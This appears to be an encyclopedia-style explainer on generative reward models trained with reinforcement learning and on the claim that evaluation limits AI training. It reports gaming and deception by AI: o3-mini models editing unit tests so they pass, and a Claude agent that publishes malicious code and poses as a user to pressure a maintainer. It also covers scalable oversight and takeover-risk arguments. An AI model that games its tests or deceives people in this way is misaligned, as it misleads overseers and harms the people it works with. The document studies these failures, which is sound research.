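# Generative reward models trained with reinforcement learning, and evaluation as a bottleneck in AI training

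## What a generative reward model is

A generative reward model is a language model that assesses another language model's answers and writes its assessment as text. It usually writes a few paragraphs of reasoning, then gives a verdict ("answer A is better") or a score (such as 7 out of 10). Researchers often call it a judge. Its main purpose is to provide the reward signal for training other language models with reinforcement learning. Since 2025, researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train the judges themselves.

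### Rewards, and tasks that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For each prompt, the policy produces one or more answers, and some procedure gives each answer a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers with high rewards more probable. Nobody has to write an ideal answer for the policy to imitate, but the policy learns whatever the reward happens to measure.

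In the 2010s, researchers working on translation and summarisation took their rewards from scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a text shares with a human-written reference. According to *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), the resulting models produced text that scored well but was not fluent. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a higher reward without doing the task better.

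One way to get a more trustworthy reward is to train only on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code with tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an openly documented family of language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for this kind of training. A program compares the answer with the known one, or checks a stated constraint, and returns yes or no. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review for statisticians, restricts the method to outputs that can be checked objectively, and adds that even there the reward usually captures only a narrow notion of quality. Such a program can't tell whether a short story is moving or whether advice to a grieving person is tactful.

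Reward hacking can still occur when a program checks the result. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3-mini models were trained on coding tasks with a weak grader that checked only whether the unit tests passed. The models learned to edit the tests, and the rate of attempted cheating rose to nearly 80%. Training with a stronger grader that penalised tampering produced a policy that did not cheat.

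### Scalar reward models

When a program cannot check an answer, the standard solution has been to learn the reward from human judgments. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions by having it reproduce example answers. They then sample pairs of answers from it, and human annotators mark the better answer in each pair. The developers use these marks to train a reward model, which is a copy of the language model with an extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number. It is called a scalar reward model because it outputs only that number, without giving reasons.

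People supply comparisons and the model has to output scores, so something must connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. If the reward model gives answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$ the scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\right)}}.$$

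Suppose the model scores two answers 2 and 1. The difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the model gives the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer people chose. If they chose the first answer, the loss is about 0.31. If they chose the second, the loss is about 1.31, and the update lowers the first score relative to the second.

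The formula depends only on the difference between scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, so a score has no meaning by itself, and a 2 on one prompt can't be compared with a 2 on another. Mahan and colleagues note that this can make the later reinforcement learning harder, and that earlier projects dealt with it by subtracting the score of a fixed reference answer. They also rearrange the formula to show that this difference equals the log-odds that the answer beats the reference. A model that outputs only preferences, and no scores, can therefore also supply a reward.

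In the last stage the policy trains on the learned reward, with a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before reinforcement learning. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that starting point, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes the movement. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and it was trained on answers that the policy may soon stop producing.

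### Prompted judges, and the step to generative reward models

A capable language model can also compare two answers when prompted to, without an extra layer or special training. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues popularized this practice in 2023 under the name "LLM-as-a-judge", and found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. The prompt that Mahan and colleagues adapted from that work tells the model to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its comparison briefly, and finish with a letter for the better answer. It also tells the model to ignore the order and length of the answers. The instruction about order is needed because prompted judges have a position bias, which means their verdict can change when the two answers swap places.

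An example from Mahan and colleagues shows how a prompted judge can go wrong. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B lists sharks, whales and dolphins, one more than the user asked for. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, worked through the criteria in its prompt one by one, gave B credit for detail under several of them, and chose B. After the researchers trained the same model on judging, it noted the miscount in its assessment and chose A.

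That trained version is what is usually called a generative reward model. It writes an assessment, as the prompted judge does, and learns from examples of better and worse answers, as the scalar reward model does. This definition has stayed fairly stable. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes generative reward models as producing critiques, criteria or other analysis before a final preference, and lists them separately from prompted judges and scalar models.

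### What the judge outputs, and how many answers it scores

Two distinctions organise the field. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets them out most fully, and *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards, uses the same two.

A scalar reward model outputs a number, while a generative one outputs only text, from which a program extracts the verdict or score. A semi-scalar model writes a critique and also computes a number outside the text. Reward models also differ in their scoring pattern. A pointwise model scores each answer separately, while a pairwise model picks the better of two. All six combinations of output type and scoring pattern exist. The last column of the table gives the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, that Liu and colleagues measured on reward-model benchmarks when they pooled eight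 judgments instead of using one.

| Output | Scoring | Example | Can rate a single answer | Gain from eight samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Pointwise | Bradley–Terry reward model | Yes | None to expect |
| Scalar | Pairwise | PairRM, which outputs one number whose sign picks the winner | No | None to expect |
| Semi-scalar | Pointwise | CLoud, which writes a critique and computes a score from it | Yes | 0.3 |
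| Semi-scalar | Pairwise | Judge scored by the probability of the word that names the winner | No | 1.1 |
| Generative | Pairwise | Judge that names the winner in text | No | 0.6 |
| Generative | Pointwise | DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues' own model | Yes | 2.7 |

A scalar model returns the same number every time for the same answer, so sampling it again adds nothing. A model that writes out its reasoning produces different reasoning with each sample, and a majority vote or an average can cancel some of the errors. CLoud gained little from this because its score hardly moved even when the critique changed a lot. The generative format should not get all the credit for DeepSeek-GRM's 2.7-point gain, because Liu and colleagues trained that model with repeated sampling in mind. An earlier stage of the model, before reinforcement learning, gained 1.5 points.

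Researchers also draw the boundary between semi-scalar and generative reward models in different places. Liu and colleagues class judges that take their score from a word's probability as semi-scalar, but the researchers who built the best-known judges of that kind call them generative.

In reinforcement learning, the scoring pattern affects how many times the judge must run. Many algorithms sample a group of answers to each prompt, and every answer needs a reward. For $G$ answers, a pointwise judge runs $G$ times, while comparing every pair takes $G(G-1)/2$ runs, as *Think Before You Score* (2026) sets out, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders to control for position bias. *RewardAnything* (2025) works through the case of ten answers, which requires 45 comparisons.

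Pointwise scores take less compute but can be coarse. In the experiments of *RRC* (2026), a pointwise generative judge gave near-certain predictions almost everywhere, so its scores barely distinguished answers of similar quality. A pointwise judge can still learn from pairwise data. *IRPM* (2026), for example, treats each score the judge samples as a random draw of the answer's quality and rewards that score according to how it compares with scores sampled for the other answer in the pair.

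### Three uses of a judge

A judge can supply the reward while a policy trains. It can also choose among finished answers. In best-of-N, a model generates N answers to one question, the judge scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A judge can also grade a benchmark, and many public leaderboards use one fixed language model to decide which of two systems answered better.

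The effect of a judge's error depends on how its scores are used. Suppose a judge scores long answers slightly too high. On a leaderboard, a wordy system will rank somewhat higher than it should, with no further harm unless developers start tuning for the leaderboard. In best-of-N, the error helps determine which answer is chosen, because the top-scoring candidate is more likely than the others to have been scored too high. In training, the policy changes in response to the error over thousands of updates, and may end up writing longer answers than any annotator ever saw.

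Gehrmann connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He also argues that research on reward models and research on evaluation metrics serve the same purpose but are largely separate; by his count, fewer than 10% of citations are between the two fields. In one of his tests, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters picked the better of two hard English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time, compared with 80% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. For Chinese to English, the metric was right 59% of the time and GPT-4o 77%.

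### How researchers trained judges before online reinforcement learning

Data for training a judge to reason was scarce, because human preference datasets record which answer people preferred but almost never why. The solution that spread in 2024 came from STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a 2022 method that has the model write its own reasoning and keeps only the reasoning that ends in the right answer.

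*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this to mathematics. Its judge reads a problem and a proposed solution, writes a step-by-step check, and then answers the question "Is the answer correct?" The score is the probability the judge gives to the word "Yes", averaged over 32 separately sampled checks. For grade-school problems, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks used as training data. Filtering these checks by their final yes or no alone would let bad reasoning through, because a guess is right half the time, so the researchers also showed Gemini a correct reference solution while it wrote.

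In one test problem, a man replaces his cable package with streaming services, two of which cost $10 each before a 20% bundle discount. The proposed solution misses the word "each" and prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16. A scalar verifier rated this solution 0.999 out of 1, while the generative verifier found the error and rated it 0.0015.

On a standard set of such problems, best-of-N selection with the generative verifier raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. Most of its advantage over the scalar verifier appears to come from the written reasoning, because a version that answered "Yes" or "No" at once did only about as well as the scalar verifier or slightly better. On college mathematics, which is far harder than anything in the training data, the share solved was 56.1% with the reasoning version and 53.0% with the scalar one.

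Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, dropped the human preference labels as well. To get pairs in which one answer was known to be worse, they had a language model answer an instruction, then write a similar but different instruction and answer that one. The second answer may be good, but it is the worse answer to the original instruction. The judge then produced up to 15 judgments of each pair, and the researchers kept one that picked the right answer. They fine-tuned the judge on these judgments and repeated the cycle. Over five rounds, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a judge picks the better of two answers. The same model trained on human labels reached 85.6%.

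Agreement with human raters on another test, MT-Bench, rose much less, from 77.8% to 78.9%. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, places self-trained judges like this one between human-grounded evaluation and evaluation without people, because many of them still depend on prompts written by people or judging formats designed by them.

Mahan and colleagues kept the human-style preference data and asked what to do with reasoning that ends in the *wrong* verdict. Their starting point was again the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For each pair of answers the model wrote several judgments, and the researchers sorted these by whether the verdict matched the label. In one variant they fine-tuned only on the correct judgments. In the other they used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of outputs marked better and worse. With $j^+$ for a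 judgment that reached the right verdict, $j^-$ for one that did not, $q$ for the judge and $q_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen reference copy, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{q(j^+)}{q_{\text{ref}}(j^+)} - \beta \log\frac{q(j^-)}{q_{\text{ref}}(j^-)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again. In place of a score stands the amount by which training has made a judgment more probable, so the model learns to move towards reasoning that worked and away from reasoning that failed.

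The variant trained only on correct judgments barely improved on the untrained model. The DPO variant improved more, but how it compared with the scalar models depended heavily on the test set. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the general instruction-following data it had trained on, it scored 73.9%, about the same as the scalar models' 73 to 74%. On RewardBench, whose pairs came from elsewhere, it scored 81.9%. The prompted model scored 77.8% on RewardBench, the best judge without written reasoning scored 78.9%, and the scalar models scored lower than both.

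The two kinds of judge differed more after training on UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, code and logic problems. On held-out pairs from the same collection, the scalar models scored about 94% and the reasoning judge 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the DPO-trained reasoning judge scored 87.2%, while the Bradley–Terry model fell below the 50% expected from random guessing. On the remaining RewardBench categories, the reasoning judge scored 75.0%, less than the 78.0% scored by the prompted model, which had no training as a judge. On this evidence, written reasoning helps mainly with unfamiliar material. A developer whose judge will see only answers like those in its training data has little reason, on accuracy grounds, to choose a reasoning judge over a scalar model.

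The source of the reasoning also mattered. When Mahan and colleagues trained the small model entirely on judgments written by the much stronger GPT-4, it scored 70.5% on RewardBench, lower than when it learned from its own judgments. Training on explanations written by a model that had already been given the correct verdict worked on familiar data but failed on RewardBench. The researchers suspect that the judge had learned to continue a kind of reasoning it would not produce itself, and so did poorly when a new task required it to start from its own.

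*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, January 2025) introduced EvalPlanner, which has the judge write a plan, carry it out and then give a verdict. The judge writes the plan before it is given the answers, using only the instruction, so it cannot tailor the plan to favour one of them. If the instruction is to extract a restaurant's name and type from a passage, the plan is to check that the answer gives both attributes, that their values match the text, and that it includes nothing else. The researchers sampled five plans per instruction and eight executions of each plan, half with the answers in reverse order, and used two rounds of DPO to train the model to prefer correct judgments to incorrect ones. With about 22,000 synthetic pairs, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 93.9% on RewardBench, then the best score for a generative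 reward model.

All these methods sort judgments by their verdicts, but a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Chen and colleagues were still working on that problem in November 2026. The methods also collect and sort judgments in large batches, so as training changes the judge, it continues to learn from judgments written by an earlier version of itself. Online reinforcement learning avoids this lag by scoring new judgments at every step. The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs per prompt and rewards each relative to the group's average. J1 and DeepSeek-GRM, both from 2025, are early examples of judges trained this way.

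*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) later compared older training methods with GRPO on a single judge, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that chose between pairs of short stories. The judge agreed with the labels 60.0% of the time before training, 60.7% with STaR, 64.7% with imitation of a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning, and 83.2% with GRPO. The labels came from another language model, so the percentages measure agreement with that model, not with human readers. The comparison does not include DPO, the strongest of the older methods in Mahan and colleagues' 2024 paper.

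## The argument that evaluation limits AI training

Researchers who train judges often justify the work by arguing that evaluation limits AI progress. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper on training a judge with GRPO, begins by stating that AI progress is "bottlenecked by the quality of evaluation" and that strong judges are a core solution. It points out that developers depend on judgments at every stage, from training to the final benchmarks. The paper treats the bottleneck as a premise and does not measure it.

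People who make this argument usually make one or more of four claims. The volume claim is that people cannot supply enough judgments to train a model. The coverage claim is that most tasks have no program that can check the result. The amplification claim is that training magnifies any error in the score. The competence claim is that people may be unable to judge work beyond their own ability.

The claims call for different remedies. If judgments are scarce, developers need a cheap judge, which only has to be as good as the people it replaces. If checking programs cover too few tasks, developers can write more of them, or use judges for tasks where nobody can write one. If training magnifies errors, developers need a judge whose mistakes are rarer or harder to exploit. And if people cannot judge the work at all, nobody has trustworthy labels for training a judge or checking its accuracy.

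### From scalable oversight to trained judges

The argument began in AI safety research. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed five practical research problems. One, which they called scalable supervision or scalable oversight, was an objective "too expensive to evaluate frequently". Their example is a robot that cleans offices. Ideally, its reward would be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody has time to do that for every training example, so the developers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that sweeps the mess under a rug then earns full reward. In this example, the shortage of careful judgment causes the reward hacking because it forces developers to use a cruder measure.

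Amodei and colleagues suggested giving the robot its true reward on only a small fraction of attempts, and training a model to predict the reward on the others. They proposed testing this first on simple control tasks, with the reward visible in a random 10% of attempts. Reward models apply much the same idea to language.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, put more weight on the range of tasks that can be scored. Researchers can see immediately whether a new method works on Atari or board games because these have scores or winners, but tasks such as answering emails and running a business have no such measure. Leike and colleagues proposed learning the reward from the user's feedback, assuming that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it.

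Leike and colleagues also considered tasks that take a lot of work to evaluate. To reward a model for writing a fantasy novel, someone has to read the novel. They proposed training assistants to help the reader by summarising the plot, checking the grammar or tracing how a character develops. People would train these assistants with feedback too, on tasks much smaller than writing a novel, and the assistants would then help people train a stronger model. The researchers left open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate from one generation of models to the next.

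Later work distinguished more sharply between the amount of evaluation required and people's ability to do it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) still names the high cost of frequent human evaluation as one of two practical challenges behind scalable oversight. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argues that for very capable systems the problem becomes people's ability to judge rather than their effort, because they may no longer be able to tell whether a system is acting in their interest or deceiving them.

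By 2024 the argument had reached people who build ordinary chat models. Interconnects' *Evaluations*, a newsletter post that announced RewardBench, called reward models the "fulcrum point" of good reinforcement learning from human feedback and said that hardly any were publicly available. It also said that evaluation was getting more expensive for academic groups. One run of AlpacaEval, a benchmark graded by a language model, cost $5 to $15, which is small for a company but adds up for an academic group testing many models.

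### How many judgments a training run needs

Consider a fairly small training run. Each step uses 192 prompts, the policy writes two answers to each prompt, and a pairwise judge compares them in both orders to control for position bias. Over 460 steps this requires

$$192 \times 460 = 88{,}320 \text{ pairs} \quad\text{and}\quad 2 \times 88{,}320 = 176{,}640 \text{ verdicts}.$$

If a person reads each pair once and needs a minute to choose, the work takes 1,472 hours, or about 37 weeks at 40 hours a week.

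A large company could pay for that. Timing is a bigger obstacle, because the policy writes each batch of answers only after learning from the previous one. With 16 annotators, training would pause for 12 minutes at every step while they judged the answers, for a total of 92 hours per run. The developers would also need new verdicts each time they changed a setting and started again, so ten runs would take 14,720 hours of human work.

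The total depends heavily on the assumptions. With eight answers per prompt instead of two, there are 28 pairs to compare instead of one, and the same run would take 41,216 hours. One minute per pair is about right only for short chat answers. If the answers were changes to a program and each pair took 20 minutes, a run with two answers per prompt would need 29,440 hours.

Developers can avoid most of this work by collecting human judgments once and training a reward model on them. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judge on 22,000 pairs, which one person could label in 367 hours at a minute each. They used machine-made labels instead, partly because human labels are costly. The volume of evaluation is therefore a good reason to automate it, which scalar reward models already do, but it does not show that the *quality* of evaluation limits training.

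### How training magnifies an error

The amplification claim has a precise form when training includes a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. For a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy that maximises the penalised reward is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If the judge scores one answer too high by $\varepsilon$, the odds of that answer against any correctly scored answer grow by an extra factor of $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. Take scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.05$. An error of 0.1 makes the odds about 7 times higher than they should be, and an error of 0.2 makes them about 55 times higher. Actual training usually stops well before it reaches this optimum, but it moves in that direction.

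A judge's errors do more harm to training when the judge repeats them. If it scores an answer 0.1 too high on one occasion and 0.1 too low on the next, the errors roughly cancel over many updates and only slow training. Errors from consistently overrating long answers don't cancel. Two judges that are each wrong on 10% of pairs can therefore differ greatly as sources of reward, depending on whether their mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

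Amplification also requires some of the human work that a reward model was meant to save. Leike and colleagues reproduced an Atari result in which a frozen reward model gave the policy higher and higher scores while the policy's real game score collapsed. They recommended that people keep labelling the policy's new outputs during training, so that the reward model could learn from the behaviour that exploited it.

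### Tasks that a program can check

If coverage is the main limit, AI should improve fastest where a program can check the result. Mathematics in 2026 fits that prediction. Mathematicians can write proofs in the programming language Lean so that a computer verifies every step. In October, OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a Lean proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported on his blog. The hypothesis is a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of another long-open conjecture in the theory of computation, VP ≠ VNP, also with Lean versions.

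AI progress in mathematics is consistent with the claim that evaluation limits training, but doesn't prove it. Lean can check a model's finished proof without having supplied the reward during training, and mathematics has other advantages, such as a large stock of problems with known answers. Lean also verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. A person still has to decide whether that statement means what mathematicians intended and whether it was worth proving.

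Software should be another favourable case, since programmers already write tests. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released it in 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and removed the faulty ones they found.

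OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. The tests required one particular implementation in 35.5% of the 138 problems and checked for features that the description never mentioned in 18.8%.

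One problem is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. Another problem describes one bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be more common. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark if all the others are sound, which is still enough to distort comparisons between the best models. Bad tests can also favour memory over skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible as written, and in one of them its reasoning included a parameter that it had learned from the project's release notes.

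Tests can also be too lenient. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, some for style but others for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

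Maintainers are inconsistent too, and METR's estimate allows for this. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had merged. They agreed more on whether a change was close, rating about 85% of those changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. An automated judge trained to predict merge decisions would have to learn from labels with this much disagreement.

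METR found far fewer wrongly rejected changes than OpenAI's audit might suggest. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 issues and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. The two results are compatible, because a test that could reject a correct solution can also reject a bad one. OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing and asked whether the tests *could* reject a correct solution. METR asked whether a maintainer would accept the particular changes that had failed.

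Cognition, which makes coding agents, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers of those projects wrote the grading criteria and spent more than 40 hours on each task. In total, they spent more than 6,000 hours, about four times the human work in the 460-step example, although developers can reuse the criteria for every model they test.

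FrontierCode runs ordinary tests, but a language model first adapts some of them to the names a solution uses, which would prevent failures like the one over `get_annotation`. Another language model grades the quality of the code change. One task requires all warnings in a program to go through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical, so a test of the output would pass. The change fails the maintainer's criteria because a later edit to the function could send the two parts of the message to different places.

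According to Cognition's own analysis, its grading accepts bad solutions 81% less often than the grading in SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had moved to. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a later version with the same combination of hidden tests and maintainers' criteria. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and it also grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them.

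These are all benchmarks, but developers who used similar tests as the reward would train a policy on the same mistakes. The benchmarks also suggest a narrower form of the coverage claim. Programmers can test much of what matters in software, but a single code change has some qualities that a test can check and others that need judgment.

### Work that people may be unable to judge

Leike and colleagues gave examples of results that an unaided person would struggle to evaluate, such as machine code, the shape of a folded protein, or a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem take years to appear. They still expected many tasks to be easier to evaluate than to perform. They compared these tasks to finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, which can take an enormous amount of time, although a proposed trip is quick to check. The analogy works only if a quick check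 exists, and for the gene it doesn't. Leike and colleagues also acknowledged that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as answering it. They argued that asking the model to explain its answer should help, though a wrong explanation can also be persuasive.

In November 2026 this worry reached a wider audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Field (2026) reported in the Forbes Australia article *'Sock puppets'* that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared people supervising a more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult. The main speaker was Paul Christiano, who had worked on the 2016 paper about scalable oversight, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026) reported in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something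 like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

According to Field, training gives models an incentive to score highly instead of to help people, and models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. A Claude agent published malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, then created a second identity that posed as a user and urged the human maintainer to accept the code. This is evidence that a trained model will sometimes deceive a person who stands in the way of its task. It is weaker evidence that models game their grading, because the agent was not being trained at the time and the maintainer was not its grader.

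In *Paul Christiano*, written after a long interview, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano does not think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. His concern is control, whereas Whitehouse and colleagues write about progress. A model that exploits flaws in its graders may still become more capable, so AI could progress without people being able to control it.

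Researchers can test part of the competence claim now. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a subject in which a model knows more than its supervisors but less than an expert. The supervisors try to get good work from the model, and the expert judges how well they did. For instance, people without medical training might supervise a model that answers medical questions, and doctors would mark the results. The design is weakest when researchers apply its findings to subjects that have no experts.

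*Safetywashing* (2024) questions this whole line of reasoning. It lists "dubious intuitive arguments" both for and against research on scalable oversight. One argument in favor is that people need scalable oversight, by definition, to supervise superhuman AI. Arguments against include that lie detectors and monitoring could serve much of the same purpose, and that a superhuman training signal is really a way to make AI more capable. Whitehouse and colleagues present something close to this last point as a benefit.

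### Other accounts of what limits progress

A long-standing alternative view is that progress depends mostly on computing power. Rich Sutton gives the best-known statement of this view in his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, where he observes that general methods using more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. On this view, a developer should spend money on larger models and longer training before worrying about subtle differences between judges. But the two explanations overlap, because a judge that reasons also needs computing power. The 460-step run requires 176,640 written assessments on top of the policy's own answers.

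Base-model ability may matter more than either. GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same problem. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, even a perfect judge gives them the same low reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about that problem. Leike and colleagues similarly argued in 2018 that training can fail even with a correct reward, because rewards are too rare or the policy explores too little.

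A stronger base model also makes a better judge. Whitehouse and colleagues report that their trained 8-billion-parameter judge picked the right answer 59.2% of the time on a test of answers whose correctness is known. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no special training as a judge scored 65.7%. A developer may therefore improve evaluation more by using a bigger model than by training the judge better.

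Training environments could be the limit for agents, which learn by acting in a working copy of a codebase, website or office system. Someone has to build those copies, and a poor one limits what the policy can practise and can also corrupt the reward. OpenAI found that some tests in the original SWE-bench failed only because of the operating system or the version of Python, so a correct solution could receive no credit. One could fairly call this flaw either a bad environment or a bad evaluation.

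A more optimistic view is that programs will take over much of the checking. The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents* reports on businesses that use such checkers. A sponsor's message accompanying Patel's interview gives a reason to expect more of them. In it, Ron Minsky of the trading firm Jane Street says that formal methods, which prove mathematically that software behaves as specified, were not worthwhile until recently. AI coding agents have now made these methods easier to apply, and the firm is hiring engineers to use them. Checkers that are easier to build would reduce the need for judges, but someone must still write the specification. FrontierCode's 40 hours per task suggest how long that can take when the work has to meet a maintainer's standard for approval.

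O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *The bitter lesson of LLM evals*, agree that evaluation is the bottleneck but reject automated judging as the solution. They argue that teams can improve an AI product only as fast as they can tell whether a change helped, and that a general-purpose judge can't measure that. For example, if a tenant asks what the penalty is for a late payment and the system replies that clause 4.2 of the lease deals with late payments, the reply is accurate but useless. A judge told to check accuracy may still give it full marks.

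They would have an expert mark real examples as pass or fail and explain each decision, then assign each resulting criterion to a separate small model. Their company, Baseten, sells this service, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their method still relies on models to apply the criteria. They disagree with Whitehouse and colleagues mostly about whether further work should go into training the judge or deciding which criteria it should apply.

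### Evidence that would separate these accounts

The most direct test of whether evaluation limits training is to train one base model several times with the same prompts, environment and number of updates, changing only the judge. People would then compare the resulting policies without knowing which judge was used for each. If the policies keep improving as the judge gets better, evaluation was limiting them, but if they soon stop improving, something else was. Higher judge scores on a fixed benchmark would not answer the question, because no policy learns from the judge there.

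Researchers should pair that experiment with one in which they keep the judge fixed and double the computing power, use a stronger base model or add environments. The comparison should include the computation used to run the judge. Otherwise, gains from a large judge could be credited to better evaluation when much of the improvement came from extra computation. Researchers should also test these changes together with a better judge, since it may help only when the policy can already produce some good answers.

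Narrower experiments would test each claim separately. For volume, developers could replace the judge with people in part of a run and see whether the policy improves. For coverage, they could introduce a checker in a field that lacked one and compare progress there with progress in a similar field. To test the case for careful human definition, they could give two teams the same number of expert hours and have one write criteria while the other labels pairs. For competence, they could run a sandwiching study in which the supervisors' verdicts supply the reward and experts mark the trained policy.

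Early evidence tentatively suggests that AI models' progress on software tests only partly carries over to what maintainers want. METR compared five models released over about 15 months and found that the share of their changes acceptable to maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than their test scores. This difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, it shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

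## How GRPO trains a judge, and what the J1 experiments found

Once someone has settled which of two answers is better, a program can check a judge's verdict by comparing the letter the judge chose with the letter of the better answer. Judging is then a verifiable task, even when answering the question is not, so developers can train the judge much as they would train a model to solve arithmetic problems.

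The labels can come from ordinary text. In *GRPO Judge Experiments*, the blogger kalomaze had a language model subtly damage copies of text passages. One passage listed the contents of a school worksheet on functions, and in the damaged copy an item broke off after "output of a function given". The judge saw both versions in random order, wrote notes and named the better one. The original always counted as better, so nobody had to rate anything. Before training, the Qwen2.5 models performed at about the level of guessing or slightly below it. A model with 7 billion parameters then learned much faster than one with 3 billion.

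The program checks only the final letter. The judge's written reasoning receives no separate reward, so training changes it only because some ways of reasoning lead to the right letter more often than others.

### A GRPO update, step by step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model, introduced GRPO. When used to train a judge, GRPO repeats four steps, with new pairs each time.

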